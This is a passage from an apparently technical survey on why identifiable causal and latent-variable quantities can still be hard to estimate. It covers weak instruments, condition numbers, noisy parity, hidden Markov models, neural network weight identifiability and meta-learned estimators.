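In causal inference, a causal analysis usually establishes first that an effect is identifiable, and statisticians then design an estimator. Maclaren and Nicholson conclude that these two tasks can't be fully separated. Whether an estimator can work depends on slopes, maximum values and the strength of an instrument, and a graph contains no information about these. This is a good argument against treating identifiability as sufficient, although it remains necessary for recovering an exact value.

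### Guarantees in the limit

Statisticians often justify an estimator by proving that it is consistent, meaning that its error shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows. An estimator is pointwise consistent if, for each model in the class, the probability of an error larger than any given ε tends to zero as n increases. It is uniformly consistent if the largest such probability over the class tends to zero.

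An investigator can calculate a large enough sample size in advance only under uniform consistency. Under pointwise consistency, every model has some sample size that is large enough, but that size may depend on which model is true, which the investigator doesn't know. The ratio σ₁₃/σ₁₂ is pointwise consistent whenever σ₁₂ is not zero, but if σ₁₂ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the required sample size has no upper limit.

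Better estimators can't solve this problem. Wei, Jha and Page (2025) prove this in *PAC-Causal Learnability* by comparing pairs of models. Suppose σ₁₂, the covariance between the instrument and the treatment, is 0.02, and the effect is 0.4 in one model and 1.4 in the other. Adjusting the confounding can make the models agree on every variance and covariance except σ₁₃, the covariance between the instrument and the outcome, which is 0.008 in one and 0.028 in the other. If σ₁₂ is 0.0002 instead, the two values of σ₁₃ are 0.00008 and 0.00028. For any sample size, a weak enough instrument makes the two models practically indistinguishable, so any estimator will often be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

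Wei and colleagues turn this argument into a general definition. A causal quantity is PAC-causal learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for every error ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which a single estimator comes within ε with probability at least 1 − δ in every model of the class. Let S be the smallest separation, on a standard statistical scale, between the data distributions of any two models whose effects differ by more than 2ε. When S is small but positive, the sample size must be at least of the order of

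log(1/δ) / S.

If S is zero, no finite sample is enough. For instruments of strength at least λ and a tolerated error of ε, S is proportional to λ²ε², so halving either λ or ε quadruples the lower bound on sample size. Every learnable quantity is identifiable, but the weak-instrument model shows that some identifiable quantities are not learnable.

The same calculation applies to the self-controlled case series, a design common in vaccine safety research. This design compares how often an event, such as a seizure, occurs during a risk period after vaccination with how often it occurs at other times in the same people. If the risk period is a fraction w of each person's observation time, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/(w(1 − w)). A risk period of 1% therefore requires about nine times as many cases as one of 10%. This design can achieve the lower bound, up to a constant factor.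 For other designs, Wei and colleagues give a sufficient sample size that also depends on how complex the target quantity is and how hard it is to estimate auxiliary quantities, such as the effects of many instruments on the treatment.

A guarantee that covers every model requires enough data for the worst case. Bynum and colleagues avoid this in their definition by judging success under a prior over models.

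Uniform consistency is even harder to achieve when the investigator must infer the causal graph from data. Methods for doing so usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so, never because effects along different paths happen to cancel. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that under this assumption no uniformly consistent estimator exists when the time order of the variables is unknown or hidden confounders may be present.

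When causal effects nearly cancel, a finite sample can lead to the wrong graph. Suppose that X raises M by 0.5 per unit, M raises Y by 0.6, and X also lowers Y directly by 0.299. With all variances equal to 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.299 = 0.001. The cancellation is not exact, so the model satisfies faithfulness, but in 10,000 samples X and Y will look unrelated. Since both are clearly related to M, a search that relies on faithfulness would infer the graph X → M ← Y and report that M has no effect on Y, when the true effect is 0.6. Several million samples would reveal the mistake, but a closer cancellation would require still more. Knowing that M came before Y would prevent the mistake.

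Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, replace faithfulness with an assumption that also limits near-cancellations. When three variables are all directly connected, the correlation left between two of them after any cancellation must be at least a fraction k of the direct effect. This makes uniform consistency possible, but investigators need a reason from outside the data to believe in a particular k.

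### Groups that rarely receive the treatment

Back-door adjustment becomes unstable when one group rarely receives the treatment. In the earlier example of knee replacements, half the people are old and half are young, and their heart attack rates are 10% and 2% regardless of the operation, so the true rate under surgery is 6%. Suppose surgeons operate on only 0.1% of the young. A dataset of 10,000 people would contain about five young people who had the surgery. If none of them has a heart attack, and the estimate for old people is exact, the estimated adjusted rate under surgery is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%. If one does, the estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

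A single record out of 10,000, or 0.0001 of the data, thus shifts the answer by 0.1, which is 0.0001 divided by the 0.001 chance that a young person has the operation. Bellot (2026), in *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation*, gives the general rule for back-door adjustment. If two data distributions differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, and K is the largest possible outcome, the worst-case difference between their causal effects is at least of the order of

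K × δ / P(x | z),

where z is the group with the smallest chance of treatment x. Strict positivity makes this chance greater than zero, but doesn't stop it from being tiny.

Bellot extends the result to graphs with hidden confounding in which no chain of two-headed arrows connects X to any of its children. The bound is smallest for the plain association P(y | x), larger for a causal effect without hidden confounders, and largest for a causal effect with them. In a simulation with 35 settings, the average sensitivity to a fixed small change in the distribution rose in the same order.

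If the chance of treatment is exactly zero in some group, identification requires further assumptions. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) explains that two candidate distributions may agree wherever both treated and untreated people exist, but have different overall averages. If the assumed class contains no such pair, extrapolation is possible. The paper also derives sample sizes for estimation outside the usual assumptions, which depend on how varied the assumed classes of models are. Restricting the class can therefore both make an effect identifiable and limit the data needed to estimate it.

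The choice of estimator can add instability. Suppose two causal models fit the data almost equally well, one with an effect of 0 and the other with an effect of 1. If a small change in the data moves their probabilities from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the effect under the more probable model jumps from 0 to 1, while the average weighted by these probabilities moves only from 0.49 to 0.51. Bellot argues that many standard methods, including regression and weighting by the chance of treatment, implicitly select a single model and can jump in the same way.

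The average is stable but can still be inaccurate. In this example it is close to 0.5, a value that fits neither model. Reporting both candidate values would be more informative.

### The condition number of causal identification

Schulman and Srivastava (2016), in *Stability of Causal Inference*, asked how much the formulas from the ID algorithm magnify errors. They used the condition number, a standard tool of numerical analysis. The relative error in a number is its error divided by its true size, and the relative error in a list of numbers is the largest among its entries. The condition number is

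the largest possible value of (relative error in the output) / (relative error in the inputs),

taken in the limit as the input errors shrink to zero. Here the inputs are the probabilities of all combinations of the observed variables, and the output is the distribution under the intervention. With a condition number of 1,000, the answer can have three fewer accurate decimal digits than the inputs. No change of algorithm can avoid this loss, because the condition number is a property of the function.

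For every α below 1/2, there are graphs with N observed variables in which an identifiable effect has a condition number at least of the order of exp(N^α). Schulman and Srivastava built these graphs in layers, so that the ID algorithm has to remove one layer at a time. At each layer, the algorithm multiplies many conditional probabilities, which compounds their errors, and then sums over a variable. Because summing could average out these errors, they chose the probabilities so that much of the error survives and enters the next multiplication.

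The proof's lower bound on the condition number grows slowly at first. It is only about 22 for a graph with 98 variables, but about 34,000 for one with 1,001. In the larger graph, an error of 0.001% in the input probabilities could change the answer by more than a third.

They also found a large class of graphs without this problem. If X is a single variable and no chain of two-headed arrows leads from X to any of its children, the condition number is at most 4N + 1. Nearly all identifiable effects in the random graphs of Plečko and colleagues met essentially this condition. Extreme magnification therefore seems rare for effects of one variable on another, at least in randomly generated graphs.

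*Condition Number Bounds for Causal Inference* (Gordon, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends the favourable result to graphs whose c-components are all small. If no c-component has more than c variables, the condition number of the ID algorithm's formula is at most N(2c)^(c+1). For a fixed c, this bound still grows only in proportion to N, but the factor multiplying N is already 64 for c = 2 and 1,296 for c = 3.

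In linear models, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the recovered parameters, even when the graph is small. Sankararaman, Louis and Goyal (2019), in *Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference*, constructed a four-variable example whose condition number, which measures how much errors are magnified, has no upper limit. They also proved that recovery is stable for some models in which no two variables are joined by both a directed and a bidirected edge, and that randomly chosen parameters have a substantial chance of meeting their condition for stability.

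A low condition number does not mean that a small sample is enough, because it measures sensitivity to relative errors, and Schulman and Srivastava note that sampling errors tend to be additive. In the instrumental variable formula, if σ₁₃ and σ₁₂ each have a relative error of 1%, their ratio has a relative error of about 2%, whether the instrument is strong or weak. But if σ₁₂ = 0.02, a relative error of 1% is an error of 0.0002, and estimating σ₁₂ that precisely would take about 25 million samples. The knee example also has a small condition number, but it involves a heart attack in a young person with a new knee, an event with a probability of one in 100,000. A large condition number is still a warning that finite data may not be enough.

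Gordon and colleagues give an example in which the condition number favours the wrong formula for a small sample. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be two-valued variables, with a hidden common cause for each neighbouring pair, and let each Sᵢ affect its own outcome Xᵢ. Two formulas give the probability that every X is 0 when an intervention sets every S to 0:

- P(X₁=0 | S₁=0) × … × P(Xₙ=0 | Sₙ=0)
- P(every X is 0 | every S is 0)

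The two formulas, one a product and the other a single conditional probability, agree on any distribution that fits the graph, but they respond differently to errors that make the estimated distribution inconsistent with it. When all combinations are equally likely, the condition number of the product grows like √n, while that of the single conditional probability is at most 2. Yet with n = 20, all the S's are 0 in fewer than one record in a million, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no usable record for the single conditional probability, whereas each factor of the product could use about 5,000. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between formulas should also depend on how accurately their probabilities can be estimated.

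The condition number also indicates how much error a slightly wrong graph can cause. If an investigator leaves out an arrow that changes the relevant probabilities by at most a small proportion ε, the resulting error in the causal effect can be roughly ε times the condition number. Deleting a weak confounder to make an effect identifiable is therefore reasonable when the condition number is small but risky when it is large.

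### Mixtures with many components

Estimating a mixture of normal distributions (a Gaussian mixture) can require an enormous sample, even when no causal structure is involved. The shares, averages and spreads of a finite number of distinct components are identifiable up to relabelling, as in the pond with two ages of fish. *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* (2010) proved that, for any fixed number of components, an algorithm can estimate these parameters in polynomial time from a polynomial amount of data. The result relies on the moments of a mixture (the averages of Y, Y², Y³ and so on) being polynomials in the parameters.

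*Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2010) reached a similar result under the minimal assumptions that no component's share is too close to zero and no two components are too similar. However, the data required grows exponentially with the number of components, and the paper proves that some exponential dependence is unavoidable.

The distance between components matters even when there are only two. Suppose two equally common groups have the same unknown spread and their averages are one standard deviation apart. Their mixture looks almost exactly like a single normal distribution, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 2.92 instead of 3. Detecting this difference with a 5% chance of error either way takes roughly 40,000 observations.

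Closeness makes components far harder to estimate when there are many of them. An example is a long row of equally common, equally spaced normal components, compared with the same row shifted sideways by half a gap. The shift changes every component's mean, but both mixtures are nearly flat, with a slight ripple that peaks at the components, and only the ripple's position distinguishes them. The table gives the height of the ripple and the approximate number of observations needed to tell the rows apart, again with a 5% chance of error.

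| Gap between neighbours, in standard deviations | Height of the ripple, relative to the average density | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 20 |
| 3 | 22% | 110 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.0000005% | 200,000,000,000,000,000 |

These figures ignore the ends of the row, where the outermost components would reveal the shift. Gradually tapering the components' shares toward the ends hides the shift there, but requires more components. The two mixtures then produce almost the same data, so the sample contains too little information to tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

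## Identifiable quantities with no known fast method of recovery

Sometimes a modest sample contains enough information to determine the target quantity, but every known method of computing it becomes far too slow as the problem grows. The standard example is learning parity with noise, or noisy parity. Some other models can represent noisy parity, so learning them in full generality is at least as hard.

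### Noisy parity

Suppose the quantity to recover is a secret subset of the positions in a 100-bit string. Each example is a random 100-bit string with a label. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 if it has an even number, except that noise flips it with probability 10%.

The distribution of the examples identifies the subset, because the parity of the true subset matches the label 90% of the time and the parity of any other subset matches it exactly half of the time. This holds even for a subset that is wrong about a single position, because the bit in that position is random. A nearly correct guess therefore fits no better than a completely wrong one, so a search can't improve a guess step by step.

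The sample can be small. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so singling one out takes 100 bits of information. A label without noise could supply at most one bit, and the noise removes an amount equal to its entropy:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469.

Each label therefore supplies at most 0.531 bits, so no method can reliably succeed with far fewer than 100/0.531, or about 190, examples. Slightly more than that are enough. With 250 examples, the true subset typically has about 25 mismatches, while the best of the other subsets has about 38.

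Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes a brute-force method for learning a parity function from noisy examples. The method draws a number of examples proportional to the number of bits n, then tests all 2ⁿ subsets of the bits to find the one whose parity disagrees with the fewest labels. This is infeasible for n = 100.

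Without noise, the problem is easy. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the sᵢ, modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). With three positions, the string 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, the string 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and the string 100 with label 1 gives s₁ = 1. So s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, and the subset contains the first and third positions. For m examples of n bits, Gaussian elimination takes on the order of mn² steps to solve such a system, as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. For 100 examples of 100 bits, that is about a million steps.

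Elimination works by adding equations together, and with noisy labels the errors accumulate. Blum and colleagues show that if noise flips each label with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

When each label is wrong with probability η = 0.1, a single label is correct with probability 90%, a modulo-2 sum of 8 labels with probability 58%, and a sum of 50 with probability 50.0007%. Elimination on 100 equations typically adds about 50 of them to find each unknown, so its answers are almost random.

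Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer labels by using many more examples. For 100 bits, one could divide each string into four blocks of 25 and proceed as follows:

1. Group the examples that agree on the last block. In each group, add one member to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros.
2. Do the same for the third block and then for the second. Each remaining string is a sum of 8 original examples and can contain 1s only in its first block.
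3. Look for the string with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The sum of its 8 labels equals s₁ with probability 58%.
4. Repeat with new examples several hundred times and take a majority vote. Then shift the positions to find the other s's.

Each round uses about 134 million examples. With the best choice of blocks, the time and the number of examples both grow like 2^(cn/log n) for some constant c, only slightly slower than exponential growth. Nobody appears to have improved on this rate for a fixed noise level, except by reducing c.

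The 100-bit problem can still be solved in practice, however. One can take 100 examples, assume that noise has flipped none of their labels, run elimination, and check the resulting subset against further examples. A batch of 100 is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, so at a billion steps a second this succeeds within minutes. With 1,000 bits, an error-free batch comes up about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries. The claim that noisy parity is hard, like NP-hardness, is about how the running time grows with n.

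### What the hardness claim rests on

Nobody has proved that noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm. Anyone can quickly check a proposed subset by counting mismatches, so a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Without a proof, researchers assume that noisy parity is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random subset with constant probability.

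The main evidence that learning parity with noise has no fast solution is decades of failed attempts to find one. Blum and colleagues relate the problem to decoding random linear codes, a classic problem in coding theory. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) points out that the problem is similar to learning with errors, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number instead of modulo 2 and underlies several encryption schemes.

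Unconditional hardness results exist for restricted classes of algorithm. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, a learner queries probabilities instead of seeing individual examples. For example, it can query the chance that the first two bits agree and the label is 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Many learning algorithms work this way. An earlier theorem that Blum and colleagues cite shows that learning a class containing d mutually uncorrelated functions requires either the number of queries or 1/τ to be at least ½d^(1/3). On random 100-bit strings, all 2¹⁰⁰ parities are uncorrelated, so a learner needs more than 5 billion queries or a tolerance below one in 5 billion. Estimating probabilities that precisely would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples.

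This bound applies even without noise, when elimination finds the subset in a million steps. The bound does not cover elimination because elimination adds individual examples together, which no statistical query can do. Lower bounds of this kind therefore rule out a broad family of methods but not all methods. The block method of Blum and colleagues is another exception. If the secret subset lies within the first k positions, with k on the order of log n × log log n, the block method finds it from noisy data in polynomial time, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm exists.

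If noisy parity is hard, as assumed, typical secret subsets are as hard to recover as the worst ones. Given examples for any secret subset, a learner can choose a second subset at random and add its parity on each example to that example's label. The new labels follow the parity of a random subset, which contains the positions that belong to exactly one of the two. A method that works for typical subsets would find this subset, and the learner could then work out the original. Other models whose hardness is derived from noisy parity may not have this property.

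### Hidden Markov models that encode parity

In a hidden Markov model, each observation depends only on the current hidden state. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) shows that four hidden states are enough to encode noisy parity. Each state combines the current random bit with the running parity of the bits in the secret positions. The observer sees every bit but not the running parity, and the final observation is a noisy copy of the complete parity.

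The table gives the possible next states, each with probability ½. In each pair, the first number is the new bit and the second is the new running parity.

| Running parity before the step | Position in the secret subset | Position not in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

If a fast algorithm could learn any hidden Markov model well enough to calculate the probability of a sequence, one could find a new string's label without noise by checking whether 0 or 1 is the more probable ending. A hundred or so labels would be enough for elimination to find the subset. Learning hidden Markov models in general is therefore at least as hard as noisy parity. Similar arguments apply to other models. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) considers distributions in which the probability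 of a string depends on only a few of its bits, and shows that learning them is equivalent in difficulty to noisy parity at suitable noise levels.

Yet hidden Markov models are generically identifiable. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider models with r hidden states, κ possible observations and the same transition probabilities at every step. They prove that 2k + 1 consecutive observations generically identify the parameters, up to relabelling the hidden states, if

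C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four hidden states, for instance, seven consecutive observations are enough if each has two possible values, and three are enough if each has four.

The two results are compatible because generic identifiability sets no limit on computing time and does not cover exceptional parameter values. The transition matrices in the parity construction are exceptional. The next state depends on the running parity but not on the current bit, so each 4×4 matrix has only two distinct rows. It therefore has rank 2 and determinant 0, while almost every matrix has a nonzero determinant.

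The hard models still matter, because models with parameters only close to the exceptional values can be just as hard. Mossel and Roch alter each transition matrix so that, with probability n^(−τ), the state stays the same instead of following the original matrix, which makes the determinants nonzero. With n = 100 and τ = 4, the alteration affects one step in 100 million, or one sequence in a million. An algorithm that used only 10,000 sequences would almost certainly receive the same data as before, so the altered model would be just as hard for it.

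Mossel and Roch also give a polynomial-time algorithm for hidden Markov models whose transition matrices have determinants above some fixed power of 1/n and whose states all have non-negligible probability. If noisy parity is hard, the altered models imply that the determinant requirement cannot be weakened much.

### Fast recovery from triples of observations

Fast algorithms for well-behaved models often use three observations that are independent given the hidden variable. The three imperfect tests in the earlier example are observations of this kind. In that example, 30% of people are infected, and each test is positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. An investigator who knows only that the tests share the same error rates can work out these three percentages from the test results. Each test is positive for 41% of people, both tests in each pair are positive for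 27.1%, and all three are positive for 22.43%.

Let a and b be the rates of positive results in the two groups. They are the roots of some equation t² − pt + q = 0. Averaging t² = pt − q over the population, and then doing the same after multiplying both sides by t, gives

0.271 = 0.41p − q and 0.2243 = 0.271p − 0.41q.

The solution is p = 1.1 and q = 0.18, so the roots are 0.9 and 0.2. The share of people in the group with the higher rate is (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. Results for pairs of tests would not be enough, because they give only two equations for three unknowns.

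Tensor methods extend this calculation to many groups and many possible observations. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, illustrate them with documents that each have one hidden topic, where the topic determines the probability of each word. The probabilities of all possible triples of words form a three-way table, or tensor, which is a sum of one term per topic:

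P(x, y, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x) μᵢ(y) μᵢ(z).

Here wᵢ is the share of documents on topic i, and μᵢ(x) is the probability of word x under that topic. Recovering the topics means splitting the table into these terms.

Splitting an arbitrary tensor is generally intractable. But if no topic's word probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', we can use the table of word pairs to change coordinates so that the topics are at right angles to each other. A simple procedure can then recover the topics one at a time. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector into the tensor until the vector settles on one topic, subtracts that topic's term, and starts again. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that a version with random restarts runs in polynomial time and tolerates small sampling errors.

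In a hidden Markov model, the first three observations are independent given the hidden state at the second step, so the same method applies. It requires that the transition matrix have an inverse, that every state have positive probability, and that no state's observation probabilities be a weighted combination of the others'. The method does not apply to the parity construction, whose transition matrix has no inverse.

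Parameters can be identifiable even when this method does not apply. Suppose there are five hidden classes and three observed variables with four possible values each. A theorem of Joseph Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues use throughout, implies that the parameters are generically identifiable up to relabelling. But because each variable has only four possible values, the five classes' probability vectors can't all be linearly independent, as the procedure above requires. Kruskal's theorem establishes that the answer is unique but doesn't give a way to find it, though other algorithms handle some cases like this.

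Researchers disagree about how much the hard cases matter. In *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008) give a fast algorithm that learns to predict sequences under similar conditions. They write that the hard models "seem divorced from" those likely to arise in practice. Mossel and Roch, however, note that in many applications the number of states changes from step to step, which gives many of the matrices a determinant of zero.

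Investigators who know the number of hidden states can partly check whether the conditions hold for their own data. In the setting of Hsu and colleagues, the conditions hold exactly when the matrix of probabilities for two successive observations has rank equal to the number of hidden states. A lower rank in the data suggests that the algorithm's guarantee does not apply, and a matrix close to one of lower rank suggests that the algorithm would need a very large sample.

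### The weights of a neural network

A neural network computes its output from layers of simple units, and its weights determine how strongly each unit influences the next layer. Enough examples of inputs and outputs from every part of the input space identify the function the network computes, but different weights can produce the same function.

A ReLU unit, a common type of neural network unit, outputs max(0, z) when its total input is z. A network with one such unit, whose incoming weight is 2 and outgoing weight is 3, computes 3 × max(0, 2x) on input x. Swapping the weights gives 2 × max(0, 3x), which is the same function. More generally, the function stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by that number, or if the units within a layer are reordered. The weights are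 therefore identifiable at most up to these symmetries.

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that if two networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function, and neither has redundant units, they differ only by sign changes and the order of their hidden units. Tanh units respond along a smooth S-shaped curve, and changing the sign of all the weights attached to one, including its bias, leaves the network's function unchanged. Such a network with ten hidden units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent sets of weights. The condition about redundancy is necessary because if two units have identical incoming weights and biases, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

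*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to tanh networks with many layers. Under conditions that hold for generic weights, the function a network computes determines even its number of layers and units. Among other things, the conditions exclude zero weights and certain pairs of weights whose ratio is a simple fraction.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. Earlier results covered only certain patterns of layer widths. The new result implies that the number of independent ways to vary the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has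 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

An open set may still be a small part of all possible weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a given trained network is identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also found open sets of weights that are not identifiable even though no smaller network with the same number of layers computes the same function. Removing redundant units is therefore not enough, as it was for Sussmann's networks. A small example with one unit in each of two hidden layers shows how this can happen:

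f(x) = c × max(0, a × max(0, x) + b) + d.

If a and b are positive, the second unit is always active, and f(x) = ca × max(0, x) + cb + d. The values a = 1, b = 1, c = 2, d = 0 and the values a = 1, b = 2, c = 2, d = −2 both give f(x) = 2 × max(0, x) + 2, but rescaling can't turn one set into the other.

### Random examples and chosen inputs

These theorems assume complete knowledge of the function and don't address how long recovery takes. Learning from random examples can be hard because small networks can compute parities. If s is the number of 1s in the secret positions, then

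max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − …

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. With 100 positions, this takes at most 100 ReLU units in one hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm that could learn to predict the output of every such network from random bit strings and noisy labels would therefore solve noisy parity. This is a worst-case argument about an artificial family of networks. It does not imply that networks trained on ordinary data are hard to learn.

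Choosing the inputs can remove the difficulty. In noisy parity, a learner could request the label of the string with a single 1 in position i. That label is sᵢ, apart from the noise. If the noise is independent each time, asking 15 times per position and taking majority votes would recover the whole subset from 1,500 labels with a probability above 99%. Hardness results based on noisy parity therefore often apply only to learners that receive random examples. The result in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* has this restriction.

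Chosen inputs can also help with ReLU networks. A ReLU network's function is made of linear pieces, and the boundaries between them are where some hidden unit switches on or off. These boundaries contain information about the weights. Rolnick and Kording introduced a framework in 2020 that uses them to reconstruct a network, and Grillo and Montúfar build on it. Someone who can choose inputs can examine the function close to a boundary, where random examples seldom fall. But no choice of inputs can distinguish the two sets of weights in the small example above, because they give the same output for every x.

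## Identifiability defined by a successful search for an estimator

Weak instruments and noisy parity show that a quantity can be identifiable without any practical way to recover it. Bynum and colleagues respond by changing the definition. Their version asks whether some estimator, from a class that an investigator can search, gets close enough to the truth often enough. It has five parts:

- a prior π, which is a probability distribution over the SCMs that the investigator considers possible
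- a class H of estimators, such as all the functions that a neural network of a certain design can compute
- a sample size n
- an error tolerance ε
- a failure probability δ

Imagine drawing an SCM from the prior and then drawing n records from that SCM. An estimator φ takes the records and returns a guess at the target quantity Θ. The target is ε-δ-identifiable, given π and H, if H contains an estimator for which

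P(|Θ − φ(data)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is taken over both draws, so an estimator may fail badly on models that are rare under the prior. PAC-causal learnability is stricter because it allows no such exceptions.

The difference matters for weak instruments. In one prior that Bynum and colleagues use, the instrument's effect on the treatment is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The instrument can be arbitrarily weak, so no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate in every model. But the effect is smaller than 0.02 in magnitude in 2% of models, so failures in those models add at most 2 percentage points to the overall failure probability.

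### Where the two definitions disagree

Suppose a thermometer always reads θ + b, where θ is how far the temperature is from the seasonal average and b is a fixed, unknown error in the instrument. Under the prior, θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 degree, and b is independent of θ and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 degrees. θ is not identifiable in the classical sense, because θ = 1 and b = 0 give the same reading as θ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and repeating the reading doesn't help.

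Yet θ can be estimated accurately from the reading. The best estimate is the reading divided by 1.01, and its error has a standard deviation of √(0.01/1.01), or 0.0995. The estimate is within 0.2 degrees of θ about 95.6% of the time, so θ is ε-δ-identifiable for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

Now suppose the thermometer has no fixed fault, but each reading has independent noise with variance 1. The average of infinitely many readings would equal θ, so θ is identifiable in the classical sense. With ten readings, however, the error of the best estimate has standard deviation √(1/11), or 0.30, and the estimate is within 0.2 degrees of θ only 49% of the time. No estimator does better, so θ fails the new test at the same ε and δ.

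The table gives the probability of being within ε for several tolerances.

| Tolerance ε | Fixed fault, any number of readings | Noise, 10 readings | Noise, 10,000 readings | Guessing 0 without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 26% | 100% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 49% | 100% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |

With 100 noisy readings, the error would have the same standard deviation as with the fixed fault, 0.0995, so the new definition gives the same result for both thermometers. The classical distinction reappears only as the number of readings grows, when the noisy thermometer approaches 100% at any tolerance above zero while the faulty one stays at 8% for ε = 0.01.

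The last column matters because a prior can produce a high success rate without using the data. If the standard deviation of θ were 0.1 instead of 1, guessing 0 would be within 0.2 degrees 95% of the time, so θ would pass the test without a thermometer reading. A high success rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for a guess that ignores the data. Bynum and colleagues often report R², which makes a similar comparison. It is 1 for a perfect estimator and 0 for one with the same squared error as always guessing the average effect.

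### Training a network to estimate effects

Bynum and colleagues search for an estimator by meta-learning, which means training a network on many simulated datasets so that it can then handle datasets it has never seen. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw an SCM from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from it and calculate the true effect, which is possible because the equations are known.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and train a network to predict the effect from the dataset.
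4. Test the network on datasets from newly drawn SCMs.

The simulated data may include experimental records as well as passive observations, each labeled by source. The network converts each record into a list of numbers, combines the lists, and produces an estimate. One design averages the lists, and another uses attention, which weights records by their relevance to each other and to the question. Most experiments used 10,000 simulated datasets for training and 1,000 for testing, and no training run took more than five hours on a single graphics processor.

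The network estimates a distribution of plausible effects. It takes a level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the τ-quantile, the value that the effect falls below with estimated probability τ. The median, at τ = 0.5, is the estimate of the effect. To find the probability that this estimate is within ε of the true effect, one computes the quantiles at many evenly spaced levels and counts the share that lie within ε of the median. If only the quantiles from 10% to 90% lie in that range, the probability is 80%. Averaging this probability over test datasets gives an overall probability of identifiability.

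Simulation also allows a more direct measurement by counting how often the median falls within ε of the true effect. The quantile method doesn't need the true effect, so it could be applied to real data. The two methods agreed where Bynum and colleagues compared them, but those datasets were drawn from the same prior as the training data. If the process behind a real dataset is very unlikely under the prior, the quantiles could be narrow and wrong.

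Plotting the probability against ε gives an identifiability curve. Each column of percentages in the thermometer table contains four points on such a curve. An investigator who can tolerate an error of 0.2 reads the curve's height at 0.2 and can compare curves for different sample sizes or kinds of data.

The search can also be done without a neural network. Bynum and colleagues also drew curves for regression and two-stage least squares, the standard method for instrumental variables, using datasets of 10, 100 and 1,000 records. The network did better, especially on small datasets, but it had the advantage of being trained on the prior that generated the test data, which the standard methods don't use.

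### Choosing what to adjust for

The first experiment concerns an effect identifiable in three ways. Z₁ affects the treatment X and another variable Z₂. A hidden variable U affects Z₂ and the outcome Y, and X affects Y. Nothing confounds X and Y, so an investigator may adjust for nothing, for Z₁ alone, or for both Z₁ and Z₂.

Earlier theory shows that, with large samples, adjusting for nothing gives a more precise estimate than adjusting for Z₁ alone. Adjusting for both Z₁ and Z₂ can be more or less precise than adjusting for nothing, depending on the equations. Adjusting for Z₂ helps because it contains information about U, which explains some of the variation in Y, but adjusting for Z₁ removes variation in X that would have helped to estimate X's effect.

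Bynum and colleagues let the prior determine the answer. They measured the trained network's root-mean-square error for each choice under two priors, with 1,000 records per dataset.

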